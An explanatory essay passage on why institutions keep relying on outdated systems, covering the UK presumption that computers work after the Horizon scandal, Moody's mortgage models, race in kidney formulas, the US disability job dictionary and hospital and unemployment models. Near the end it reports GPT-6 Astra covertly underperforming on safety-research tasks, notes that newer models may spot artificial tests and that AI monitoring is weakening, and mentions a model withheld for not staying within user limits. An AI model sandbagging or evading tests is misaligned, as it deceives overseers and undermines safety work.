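Section 69 might not have protected the defendants. Before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture. Courts convicted two of its users, Patricia Owen and Steve Marston, in 1998, while section 69 was still in force. Both cases have since gone back to the Court of Appeal, and in May 2026 the Post Office confirmed that it would contest the appeals. Campaigners believe the convictions were wrong, and if so, section 69 did not prevent them.

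Fujitsu's staff also kept giving the assurance that section 69 had required, years after Parliament repealed it. Mr Justice Fraser noted that their witness statements in 2010 used a standard passage saying that the system had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the information. A Fujitsu witness used the passage again in the trial before him. Its wording closely follows section 69, and a court that still applied the section might well have accepted it as proof.

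But even an honest prosecutor cannot disclose a bug that nobody has found, and the outcome may then depend on whether the prosecution has to prove that the computer worked. The presumption also gives prosecutors less reason to look for faults, because they need no evidence of reliability until the defence raises a doubt. The Post Office's secrecy probably explains more of the Horizon convictions than the presumption does, although the presumption made the secrecy more damaging.

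Bentham's Gaze proposes a procedure that would deal with both problems. If a defendant had reasonable grounds to challenge important computer evidence, the party relying on it would have to search for records of known bugs, audits of the system and evidence that its managers controlled changes properly. Someone with suitable authority and knowledge would have to confirm that the search was adequate. Poor records, or records showing many bugs or a relevant one, would lead to a closer examination. A dishonest organisation could still hide its records, but missing records would themselves be a reason to investigate.

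### Would a stricter rule stop the courts?

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still suitable. It suggested that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or a fraud-detection program's output, but not material that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The distinction is not entirely clear, since a modern breathalyser also calculates its result from what a sensor detects.

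The consultation closed that April. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, told the Lords in March 2026 that respondents had disagreed about whether there was a problem, and that even experts who wanted reform could not agree on how to define computer evidence (Parallel Parliament, *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026*, 2026).

The government was cautious about reform mainly because of the burden on the courts. Levitt said that prosecutors rely on some kind of computer evidence in an estimated 90% of criminal cases, and that most of it, such as CCTV footage or hospital notes, is uncontroversial. Without the presumption, prosecutors would have to prove in each case that the device had worked. In a rape case that turned on social media messages, they might need a statement from a foreign company that British authorities cannot compel to provide one. The trial might then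 be delayed or never take place, which would harm other victims.

Two earlier ministers, one Conservative and one Labour, had given almost the same reason in 2024. Baroness Kidron, who supports reform, drew the opposite conclusion from it in the February debate. She argued that if computer evidence is everywhere, it is even more important that the law does not exempt it from scrutiny.

Arbuthnot replied that other countries manage with stricter rules. Citing a letter from Levitt, he said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that German systems must meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output, and that India has a strict statutory process for authenticating such evidence. He added that criminal courts in these countries have not stopped functioning (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*). Levitt answered that the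 comparisons needed more work.

The comparisons show that a criminal justice system can function without England's presumption, but they are little help in judging how difficult it would be for England to change. French and German judges take a larger part in gathering and testing evidence, so the burden on prosecutors differs. India relies on a certificate whose conditions closely resemble those of section 69, so its experience may show only that courts can process large numbers of certificates. A certificate would not help a defendant if the person signing it did not know about a bug.

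England's own courts also worked under section 69 for well over a decade, though they handled far less digital evidence then than they do now.

The 90% figure matters most for a rule that would require proof of reliability in every case. If prosecutors brought 100,000 cases, 90,000 would involve computer evidence. If they had to prove reliability only when the defence made a reasonable challenge, and this happened in 2% of those cases, they would do so 1,800 times instead of 90,000. The true share is unknown. Levitt, who has worked as a defence barrister, expects that defence lawyers would challenge whatever they could, so the share would depend heavily on how strictly judges decided which challenges were reasonable.

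### From an amendment to court rules

In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have brought back section 69. Levitt objected that it was broad enough to bring the criminal courts to a standstill, but said there was a stronger case for a rule limited to convictions based solely or mainly on computer evidence. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment and proposed a narrower one on 10 March.

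The new version would have abolished the presumption but kept routine evidence easy to admit. Courts could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Levitt thought even this version would cover material such as police body camera footage, and that a mistake in an Act of Parliament would be hard to correct. She offered to ask the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for criminal courts, to strengthen safeguards and disclosure where computer evidence could decide an issue. Court rules are quicker to make and easier to change than Acts. Chakrabarti accepted the offer and withdrew her amendment.

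The bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026, published on 8 May without a clause on the presumption (UK Parliament, 2026). The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee had already considered new rules on 1 May. Its members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked, and approved draft rules, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the members of the Lords who had taken part in the debate (*Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026*, 2026).

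The draft may do less than Levitt's offer suggested. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft's purpose as encouraging people to comply with existing conditions. Under one of these, in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, whoever relies on the output must prove that the information was accurate. But the same section expressly preserves the presumption that a "mechanical device" has been properly set or calibrated. Rules that only enforced section 129 would help a defendant when somebody had typed in a wrong figure, but not when the software had turned correct figures into a wrong total.

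The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee signed its next set of rules on 12 June 2026. The minutes, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), do not mention computer evidence or record the Lords' view of the draft.

### The four questions

The presumption was warranted for traffic lights and speedometers, and it probably still is for a CCTV recording that nobody disputes. It was probably never warranted for a large accounting system whose output is the main evidence of a crime. The Law Commission extended a rule that worked for simple devices to machines that fail differently. The problem, which Horizon exposed, began when courts put the rule to this new use.

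The Law Commission explained the reason for the presumption in a public report, so the reason is still known. But courts forgot the condition that a defendant without access to the machine should need very little evidence to rebut the presumption. Without that condition, the rule was much harsher than the one the Commission had defended.

The defence of the presumption has also changed. In 1997 the Law Commission argued partly from convenience, but it also maintained that the rule would be fair to defendants. In February 2026 Levitt accepted that the rule could create "an enormous obstacle for defendants" but defended keeping it for the time being, mainly because of the effect removing it might have on the courts. Unlike the later explanations that Holmes found for old legal rules, this reason might be sufficient, because whether a rule is warranted depends partly on the burden of changing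 it. To know whether it is sufficient, the government would need to estimate how many challenges a narrower rule would produce and how many wrongful convictions it would prevent.

Courts still apply the presumption, though lawyers are probably more willing to question it than before 2019. Levitt told the Lords that saying the word "Horizon" was enough for now, but that people forget quickly and the new safeguards would have to work after the memory of Horizon had faded.

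## Case histories of credit ratings, a kidney formula and a job dictionary

English courts took a presumption that had worked for traffic lights and extended it to accounting software. American financial regulators did something similar with credit ratings, which had a long record for company bonds before anyone applied them to bundles of risky home loans. The histories of credit ratings, a formula for kidney function and a government list of jobs are unusually well documented.

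### How Moody's rated home loans

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Agencies such as Moody's give their best rating, AAA, to debts they expect almost never to default. Before 2008, American banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold investors slices of each bundle. The safest slice had a cushion, so that if the cushion was 20%, investors in that slice lost nothing until losses exceeded 20% of the bundle. Moody's used a computer model to estimate how much the loans would lose and how large a cushion a AAA slice needed.

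The estimates were badly wrong. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

*Algorithmic Routines and Dynamic Inertia* (Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser, 2022) examines Moody's mortgage models from 2000 to 2007, using the Commission's records, which include interviews with 19 current or former Moody's employees. Moody's introduced a more sophisticated model, M3, in 2003 and a version for subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit, in 2006. Omidvar and colleagues identify four ways in which a company can keep revising a model and still fail to adapt.

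An institution can adjust a model but keep the theory behind it, which researchers call bounded retheorization. When Moody's built its subprime model, it reused the simulation of the economy from an earlier model, M3, and estimated losses on subprime loans from the record of safer loans. Its chief credit officer later testified that years of success may have led managers "to merely fine-tune the existing system".

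The "sedimentation" of assumptions happens when a company keeps using the same data although it knows that conditions have changed. Moody's wrote in 2003 that new technology gave lenders tighter control over the loans they made. It trusted the information lenders supplied about borrowers, and until 2007 it saw no need for the results of independent checks. Meanwhile, lenders were lowering their standards and asking for less proof of income.

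Moody's also assumed that a borrower's credit score was the best predictor of default. In an article for Warwick Business School, the same researchers call these "buried assumptions" and point out that people had found ways to inflate their scores. A borrower with a score of 700 in 2006 could therefore be riskier than one with the same score in 2000, but the model would rate them alike. A managing director at Moody's recalled that a senior committee he sat on never discussed the decline in lending standards.

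A company can also rely on simulations to anticipate change. Moody's tested each bundle of loans in 1,250 simulated futures, with different paths for unemployment, interest rates and house prices. It based these on past data, in which house prices had fallen in individual states but not across the country. Suppose a security loses money only if prices fall in two regions at once, and each region has a 10% chance of a fall. The risk of loss is 1% if the regions are independent, but 10% if they always fall together. Moody's allowed for links between states, but estimated them from years without a national fall. Running more scenarios based on the same data would not have corrected those estimates.

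The fourth mechanism is specialized compartmentalization, in which different experts handle different parts of a model and nobody is responsible for the whole. At Moody's, mathematicians built the simulation, analysts chose many of the settings, and rating committees decided how far to follow the results. One developer complained in a 2007 email that the analysts' ad hoc rules were leading to "models that ape analysts' expectations". If analysts adjust a model until it gives the answer they expect, its agreement with them is not evidence that they are right.

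Omidvar and colleagues show convincingly that a company can update a model repeatedly without testing its main assumptions. It is less clear how much this contributed to the bad ratings. The witnesses spoke after the crisis, when an honest mistake was a more comfortable explanation than greed. The banks that sold the securities also paid for the ratings and could take their business to another agency.

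Rating committees sometimes gave better ratings than the model supported. In 2007 Moody's told Citigroup that, for one deal, the committee had agreed to a smaller cushion against losses than the subprime model indicated. Many of Citigroup's securities were downgraded within a year. In that deal, deferring to the model would have been safer than overruling it.

### Ratings written into law

Many investors could not ignore ratings even if they doubted them. In 1936 US regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using the ratings of a few recognised agencies to decide how much capital brokers needed. Later rules used ratings to limit what money market funds could buy and to set how much capital insurers and banks needed. From 2002, a bank generally needed $4 million of capital to hold $100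 million of ordinary home loans, but only $1.6 million to hold the same amount of AAA securities made from such loans.

The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in "The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?" (1999) that rating agencies were selling "regulatory licences". A company that wanted to sell bonds to banks or funds needed a good rating, whether or not the rating contained new information. Partnoy pointed out that agencies often changed a rating only after the bond's price had moved. An agency could lose its reputation for accuracy and still keep its customers, because the law required them to have ratings.

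Ratings could still be informative. W. Braddock Hickman's 1958 study of American company bonds found that those with lower ratings had defaulted more often. Investors often used ratings even when no regulation required them to. Partnoy's argument explains why demand for ratings could survive a decline in their quality, but it does not establish whether their quality had declined.

The property company Zillow had a stronger incentive than Moody's to notice its mistakes. In 2018 it began using its own algorithm to price and buy homes, which it planned to renovate and resell. The algorithm failed to keep up with a volatile market in 2021, and Zillow lost an average of $25,000 on each home it sold in the last quarter of that year, according to the Warwick Business School article. Zillow decided to close the business that November. It learned the true price of each home within months and bore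 the losses itself, whereas Moody's might wait years to see whether a loan defaulted, and investors bore most of the losses.

Congress tried to end regulators' reliance on credit ratings with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act (2010), which told federal agencies to replace every reference to ratings in their regulations with another standard of creditworthiness. Banks, for example, now have to judge for themselves whether a bond's issuer can meet its commitments. The SEC removed the ratings requirements from its main rule for money market funds in 2015.

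Section 939A removed a legal requirement to use ratings, but Congress did not provide an equally cheap alternative. The section did not forbid anyone to use them, and it did not cover state insurance regulators or private contracts. A small bank with no analysts may still look at the rating first. Even the Federal Reserve used ratings in 2020 to decide which companies' bonds its emergency programme could buy.

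### A multiplier for Black patients

Doctors judge kidney function by how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring this directly is slow and expensive, so they usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. Creatinine builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less, but people with more muscle also tend to have more of it.

*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces how race entered the calculation. In 1999, researchers developed a formula using data from 1,628 patients with kidney disease. Black patients had higher creatinine than white patients of the same age, sex and measured kidney function, so the formula multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.21. Study staff had assigned race by skin colour, and the analysis counted Hispanic and Asian patients as white.

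The researchers supported the adjustment by stating that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". Mohottige and colleagues object that the studies the researchers cited for this had unrepresentative samples and lacked validated measures of muscle. In 2009, a new formula that drew on ten studies reduced the multiplier to 1.159.

Laboratories built the multiplier into their software when they began reporting estimated kidney function automatically with each creatinine test. Many printed two results, one for African American patients and one for everyone else, so a doctor could use the multiplier without knowing where it came from. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) notes that more than 65% of North American laboratories used the 1999 formula, although an international guideline recommended the more accurate 2009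 version.

The multiplier could delay a transplant. American patients can start to gain time on the waiting list once their estimated kidney function falls to 20, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains. A white patient with an estimate of 18 would qualify, but a Black patient with the same figure before multiplication would have an estimate of 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, above the cut-off. The Black patient would qualify only when the figure before multiplication fell to 17.3. If it fell by 2 points a year, that would take about 16 months longer than falling to 20.

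Medical students and other campaigners challenged the practice, and a few hospitals dropped the multiplier, starting in 2017. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which in 2021 recommended a new formula without race. To produce it, researchers had removed the multiplier and recalculated the other terms.

### Was the multiplier accurate?

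Williams argues that the task force made the estimates worse. On average, the 2009 formula overestimated kidney function by 3.7 points in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The 2021 formula underestimates it by 3.6 points in Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 in others, so the average error is about as large as before for Black patients and larger for everyone else. Williams cites a projection that about 5.5 million non-Black adults would lose a diagnosis of kidney disease and 434,000 Black adults would gain one. He would prefer separate formulas for the two groups.

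Williams also points out that the researchers calculated the multiplier from measured kidney function, not from assumptions about muscle. Muscle mass was only a possible explanation for what they found. Even if that explanation is wrong, the multiplier could still improve the estimates, just as groups in the anagram experiment could follow a good practice for made-up reasons.

The figures support Williams's point about average accuracy, but they don't settle which formula doctors should use. An estimate that is too high can delay a transplant, while one that is too low can lead to unnecessary treatment or too small a dose of a drug. The old formula's estimates for Black patients were, on average, too high. The multiplier also worked poorly in several African countries and for some Black patients in Europe. Williams attributes the African results to lower muscle mass in those populations,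 but if muscle mass is what matters, race is a crude way to adjust for it.

It may be better to also measure cystatin C, a substance in the blood whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. A formula that combines the two is more accurate than a formula based on either alone, and the task force recommended that doctors use cystatin C more widely. So whether the multiplier was still warranted in 2021 depends partly on whether the alternative was the new creatinine formula or a second blood test, which costs more.

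### Giving patients their time back

From 27 July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, required kidney formulas that did not include race. At first this did not help Black patients who were already on the waiting list. A second policy, described in OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, took effect on 5 January 2023 and required hospitals to work out which of these patients would have qualified earlier without the race multiplier and to backdate their waiting times.

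HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) summarises a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, which found that 21,119 patients had gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting-time credit by June 2025, or 51,061 years in total. The usual wait is three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). When the policy began, transplants among Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, with no significant change among other patients. The study compared trends before and after the policy, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

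The reason for the multiplier was still in a published paper, but many of the records needed to correct its effects had been lost. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026), 274 Black patients at one hospital were eligible for a correction, but 104 could not receive it because they lacked the necessary laboratory records. Only 109 received extra time, ranging from one month to 21 years, and nine had died.

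### The Dictionary of Occupational Titles

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) still decides disability claims using a list of jobs last updated in 1991. By law, adults qualify only if they can't do their past work or any other work that exists in significant numbers in the national economy. The work doesn't have to be nearby, and there doesn't have to be a vacancy. Officials therefore need to know what jobs exist and what each one requires.

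In the 1960s, court decisions and a change in the law required the SSA to consider such work, and it chose the best source it could find, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. The Labor Department had created the dictionary in 1938 to help place people in jobs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations* (2025). The dictionary eventually described more than 12,000 occupations, from administrative clerk to reptile farmer, including the strength and training each required.

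In 1978 the SSA used the dictionary to build tables called the grids. An official looks up a person's age, education, work experience and physical capacity, and the table shows whether that person counts as disabled. For example, someone limited to sedentary work who is 55 or older, did not finish high school and has only done unskilled work counts as disabled, but someone aged 18 to 44 with the same physical limit and work history who cannot read does not. The tables are based on a figure of about 200 unskilled sedentary occupations, which comes from a 1966 supplement to the dictionary.

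Many people do not fit a table exactly, and an official can deny them benefits by naming occupations, usually three, that they could still do. In 2022, about 36% of denials in the main disability insurance programme, and 44% of denials to adults in the programme for people with low incomes, were based on the person's ability to do other work.

### Why the dictionary stayed in use

The Labor Department replaced the dictionary with a new database in 1998, but the SSA found the database had too little detail about the physical demands of jobs and nothing about the mental ones. In 2008 the SSA began developing its own replacement, and since 2012 it has paid the Bureau of Labor Statistics to survey employers. It had hoped to begin using the new system in 2016. The SSA's *Occupational Information System (OIS) Project* reports that by 2024 the project had cost more than $300 million and the survey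 had produced results for 477 occupations.

The SSA still could not simply replace the dictionary with the new survey. Its rules use the dictionary's definitions of "sedentary" and "light" work, and the survey groups jobs into several hundred broad categories instead of more than 12,000 narrow ones. The SSA first planned to fit the new information to its existing rules, then decided the rules needed larger changes.

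New rules would also change who qualifies for benefits. They could help people who can do only jobs that have disappeared and exclude some who now qualify but can do newer kinds of work. The SSA has not published an estimate of the overall effect.

Officials knew the dictionary was old. Krause (2023), in *Update on Obsolete Jobs*, written for an organisation of lawyers and others who represent disability claimants, notes that a study commissioned by the SSA identified at least five obsolete jobs in 2011. Yet in 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that officials were still telling people they could work as "addressers", a job that involved addressing envelopes by hand or typewriter (cited in RealClearMarkets, *Social Security Disability Needs New Data, Not New Policies*, 2025).

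### Astronomers and addressers

In June 2024 the SSA told officials who were denying benefits to stop citing 114 occupations as other work a person could do. Its instruction, *Isolated Occupations We Will Not Use to Support a “Not Disabled” Finding*, calls these jobs "isolated" rather than obsolete. The list includes telegraphers and several kinds of watch assembler, but also astronomers and historians, who still exist in small numbers. Officials could still deny benefits to someone who had recently done one of these jobs and was able to return to it.

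Addressers were not on the list. The SSA had looked for modern job categories with fewer than 1,000 workers in each of nine regions, then removed the dictionary jobs that belonged to them. This method can miss a vanished job if its modern category also includes common jobs. For example, a category with 40,000 clerks and no addressers would pass the test, and "addresser" would stay in the dictionary.

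The SSA treated addressers separately, as one of 13 occupations, including nut sorters, that courts had questioned and that officials could cite only with stronger evidence. This change probably affected more decisions than the ban on citing astronomers, since officials would rarely have suggested that job to an unskilled worker. The Social Security Administration (2024) maintained that its decision process as a whole "remains sound".

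The plan to replace the dictionary then stalled. In November 2025, officials told a disability advocate that the government had abandoned a rule that would have introduced the new data, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA abandons planned disability program overhaul expected to cut benefits for thousands* (2025). Advocates had opposed the rule because it was also expected to change how age and education counted. One researcher estimated that if the rule reduced eligibility by 10%, 500,000 people could lose access to disability insurance over ten years. Opponents of those cuts therefore had a reason to prefer the old system, although its outdated job listings could also deprive their clients of benefits.

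In February 2026 the Department of Labor (2026) said it was still conducting the survey at the SSA's request. But the Empire Justice Center's *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the SSA's list of planned regulations that July omitted the abandoned rule. In October, 35 years after the dictionary's last update, the SSA revised the old method's instructions for judging whether a person's limitations reduce the number of occupations open to them (Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026)).

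### Obsolete, disputed or forgotten

The four questions give different answers in each case.

| | Did the warrant once hold? | Has it lapsed? | Have the people in charge forgotten the reason? | Does deference continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings in federal rules | Probably, for company bonds | It probably never held for subprime securities | No | Mostly not by law, but often by choice |
| Moody's mortgage models | Possibly, for safer loans | Yes, as lending standards fell | Partly | Committees followed them only in part |
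| Kidney multiplier | Probably, as an average correction | Disputed | No | Mostly ended after 2021 |
| Job dictionary | Yes | Almost certainly for some jobs | No | Yes |

The dictionary is the clearest example of people continuing to defer to a system after they knew its basis was out of date. The SSA can say why it adopted the dictionary, what is wrong with it and what should replace it. The obstacles are the cost of rewriting the rules and disagreement about who should receive benefits, so better records would not solve the problem.

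Moody's comes closest to having forgotten its original reasons. The head of its mortgage ratings said that few people understood how the model worked. But Moody's had published its assumption about lenders' technology in 2003, so the assumption was available to anyone but went unexamined. In the kidney case, the 1999 paper was always available, though a doctor who knew only the muscle explanation might not have known that the multiplier came from a statistical comparison.

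So none of these cases documents an institution that kept following a system after everyone in charge had forgotten the reason for it. This does not show that such cases are rare. Researchers can reconstruct a history only if someone kept the documents, and an inquiry usually begins because someone noticed a problem. A system whose purpose everyone has forgotten, and whose failures attract little notice, is unlikely to be investigated or studied.

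Cases chosen because they failed also cannot show how often old systems fail, or which features make failure more likely. Omidvar and colleagues chose Moody's as an extreme case, which is a good way to find possible mechanisms but not to measure their effects. Suppose that 1,000 companies use an old model, and 900 of them divide responsibility for it among specialists. If 9 of those 900 companies and 1 of the other 100 suffer a disaster, the failure rate is 1% in both groups. Researchers who studied only the 10 disasters would find divided responsibility in 9 of them, and might wrongly conclude that it makes failure more likely. To find out whether it does, they would also have to study the 990 companies where nothing went wrong.

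## Who checks that reliance is still justified, and what ends it

Unlike case histories, surveys of a whole field can show how often people check the systems they rely on. American researchers have surveyed hospitals about models that predict patients' health, and state governments about models that pick out unemployed people who need help finding work.

### What American hospitals report

Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed the American Hospital Association's 2023 annual survey of US hospitals' computer systems. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, according to a summary by the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. Of these, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients, but only 44% had tested them for bias, for example by checking whether a model raised more false alarms about one racial group than another. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are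 testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were less likely to report testing if they used models for billing or outpatient follow-up. Nong and colleagues suspect that hospitals mistakenly regard administrative uses as less risky.

Testing seems to have become more common since then. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that the share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% in a year, and the share that had tested them for bias rose from 44% to 57%. In 2024, 58% of hospitals monitored all or most of their models after introducing them. Testing was less common at independent hospitals, where 41% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in chains.

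These figures probably overstate how many hospitals revalidate their models. Hospitals reported what share of their models "have been evaluated" with data from the hospital or its chain, and the question set no time limit. The hypothetical hospital could truthfully answer "all", because it tested its score in 2012. The survey had no question about what the hospital had compared the model with, or whether anyone acted on a bad result. Only 51% of hospitals replied in 2024. Chang and colleagues adjusted for differences in size, ownership and location, but hospitals that test their models may also be more willing to answer questions about it.

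In 2024, 82% of hospitals using predictive models reported testing at least a few of them for accuracy and 15% did not know, leaving about 3% that said they had tested none. The "don't know" answers may be the most revealing, because the association had asked for answers from whoever knew most about the hospital's computer systems, usually the chief information officer. If that person can't say whether anyone has tested the models, the hospital may be close to forgetting its justification for relying on them, although a colleague in another department might still know.

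Most hospitals (74%) named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluating models. Chang and colleagues liken this to banks, where the staff who use a model, the risk managers and the internal auditors each check it. Several independent checks are better than one, but the survey cannot show whether hospitals have those or divided responsibility of the kind Moody's had.

Testing a model on a hospital's own patients can show that it performs worse than its developer reported. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. When they compared patients who had sepsis with patients who didn't, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, whereas Epic had reported between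 76% and 83%. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Epic later rebuilt the model and recommended training it on each hospital's own data (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, *The Fall of an Algorithm*, 2024).

### Worker-profiling models left alone since the 1990s

In 1993 Congress told the states to identify people claiming unemployment benefits who were likely to use up their full entitlement, usually 26 weeks, and to refer them to services such as help with job searches. Most states built a statistical model that scores each claimant on facts such as education, last occupation and time in the last job. The federal Labor Department advised states to reassess their models about every three years, because the job market changes, but it did not require this or monitor whether states did it.

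*Unemployment Insurance* (2007), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that 30 of the 53 states and territories surveyed in 2006 had not changed the variables in their worker profiling models since introducing them in the mid-1990s. Sullivan, Coffey and colleagues, who carried out the survey for the Labor Department, put the number at 29 in *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models* (2007). Twelve states still classified claimants' occupations by the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the list of jobs that disability officials also kept using. In Illinois, outdated job codes meant that the model no longer picked out some occupations whose members often used up their benefits, and picked out others whose members did not.

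The officials GAO interviewed still knew what the models were for, but Wisconsin had nobody with the expertise to revise its model, and California had more urgent uses for the money. A 2003 study had found that California's model underestimated how many people would use up their benefits, but in 2007 the state was still working on an update.

Sullivan and colleagues also tested how well the models worked. In Arkansas, 49.9% of claimants (26,273 people) used up their benefits. The researchers took the 26,273 claimants with the highest scores and counted how many of them had done so. A perfect model would give 100%, and picking names at random would give 49.9%. The state's model gave 54.64%. They put such results on a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect):

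effectiveness = 1 − (100 − h) / (100 − a)

Here h is the percentage of high scorers who used up their benefits and a is the percentage of all claimants who did. For Arkansas, effectiveness was 1 − 45.36/50.1, or about 0.095. When the researchers revised the model, h rose to 57.62% and effectiveness to 0.154.

In all nine states where a revised model could be built, it did better than the old one, but the gain varied. Effectiveness rose from 0.164 to 0.243 in West Virginia but only from 0.165 to 0.170 in Texas. Nearly all the old models tested beat random selection, though often only slightly. Iowa's scored 0.010 with a standard error of 0.012, so it may have been no better than random. GAO heard of another state whose model had been little better than random before it was updated.

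According to the U.S. Department of Labor, all 53 jurisdictions answered the survey, but only 34 supplied data on claimants and the researchers could assess only 28. These results therefore leave out 25 jurisdictions, whose models may have been better or worse.

An old model may therefore still be worth relying on. Arkansas was better off with its 1990s model than with no model. Whether it should have paid for a new one depends on what the improvement was worth. The revised model would have identified about 780 more people who were going to use up their benefits. Early studies cited by GAO found that referring a claimant to services saved between $55 and $320 in benefits. If referring each of the 780 had saved that much, and referring the people they replaced on the list would have saved nothing, the state would have gained between $43,000 and $250,000. But states referred only 15% of the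 claimants they scored to services, so the real gain would have been much smaller. A state official who put off the update may have made a reasonable choice, but without a test could not have known whether the state's model was like Texas's, which hardly needed revising, or like Iowa's.

The Labor Department later offered states money to revise their models, according to GAO. Eleven years after the first review, GAO's *Reemployment Services* (2018) still concluded that the department could do more to help states choose which claimants to assist.

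### Why a new version needs its own tests

The profiling models became outdated because nobody changed them. Suppliers change newer software often, but an update can give it different faults from the version people tested, even though its name and place on the screen stay the same.

A more accurate version of a tool can lead to worse decisions, as Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019) showed in experiments on updates to AI advisers. Suppose version 1 of a dosing tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, and its 10 errors all involve children. Staff have learned this, so they check every child's dose and catch the errors. Version 2 is right in 95 cases, but its 5 errors involve patients with kidney disease, whose doses nobody checks, so five errors now reach patients where none did before.

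Changes in the behaviour of large AI models can be hard to foresee. OpenAI's "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026) describes tests of its model GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks that differed only in their descriptions. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main results. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as making AI more capable, and about 10% when it was described as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so anyone who relied on Sol's results to judge Astra would have missed the problem. OpenAI's researchers became suspicious partly because a project that had been stuck for days with Astra moved quickly once they switched to another model.

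Tests can also go out of date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company runs the same tests on successive models to catch faults that return, but that a newer model may recognise that a test is artificial even if it seemed realistic to an older one. Developers can also have one AI system review the actions and written reasoning of another. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. A developer that relied on it for last year's model therefore has to check that it still works for this year's.

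The old version's record is still a reason to try the new version, and the old version is a natural standard for judging it. A hospital could run both on the same patients for a few months and follow the old one until the new one had performed well enough to replace it. This would work only if the supplier told the hospital about the update and kept the old version available.

Governments can also change a tool's effects without retesting it or announcing the change. In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, Talbert (2026) gives the example of a risk assessment that US immigration officers use when deciding whether to detain someone. The agency removed "release" from the recommendations the software could make, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases. Talbert proposes that agencies give the public notice and a chance to comment before making changes that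 substantially affect outcomes.

### How institutions came to drop a system

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. By the time of the study, the owners had abandoned 24 of the systems, at least in some places, and still used the other 16.

The campaigns tended to pass through six stages, though not always in order. People discovered that a system existed or was doing harm (discovery) and gathered evidence about it (diagnosis). They publicised what they had found (dissemination) and argued with the owners (dialogue), who then repaired the system, dropped it or did nothing (decision). The sixth stage, which Johnson and colleagues call "death", is the aftermath, when owners switch to something else and people may seek redress.

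The reasons for the decision and the time it took varied widely. The table also includes a case in which a company's own tests were enough to prompt it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users had set.

| System | What prompted the ending | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | The company's own tests | It never reached the public |
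| Formula that adjusted English students' A-level exam grades in 2020 | Protests by students | Four days after students received their results |
| Oregon's risk score for reports of child abuse | A press investigation | Two weeks after the story, four years into a pilot |
| Twitter's tool for cropping photographs | Complaints from users, then the company's own tests | About eight months after the complaints |
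| Arkansas's formula for allocating home care | A lawsuit | About three years after its introduction |

The Oregon case shows that the event that prompts officials to drop a system can have only a loose connection to how well the system performs. The Associated Press story was about the score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which had inspired Oregon's, but Oregon dropped its tool while Allegheny County kept using its own. Press attention probably made Oregon officials review a tool they had left alone for four years, but the timing alone cannot show that they would otherwise have kept it.

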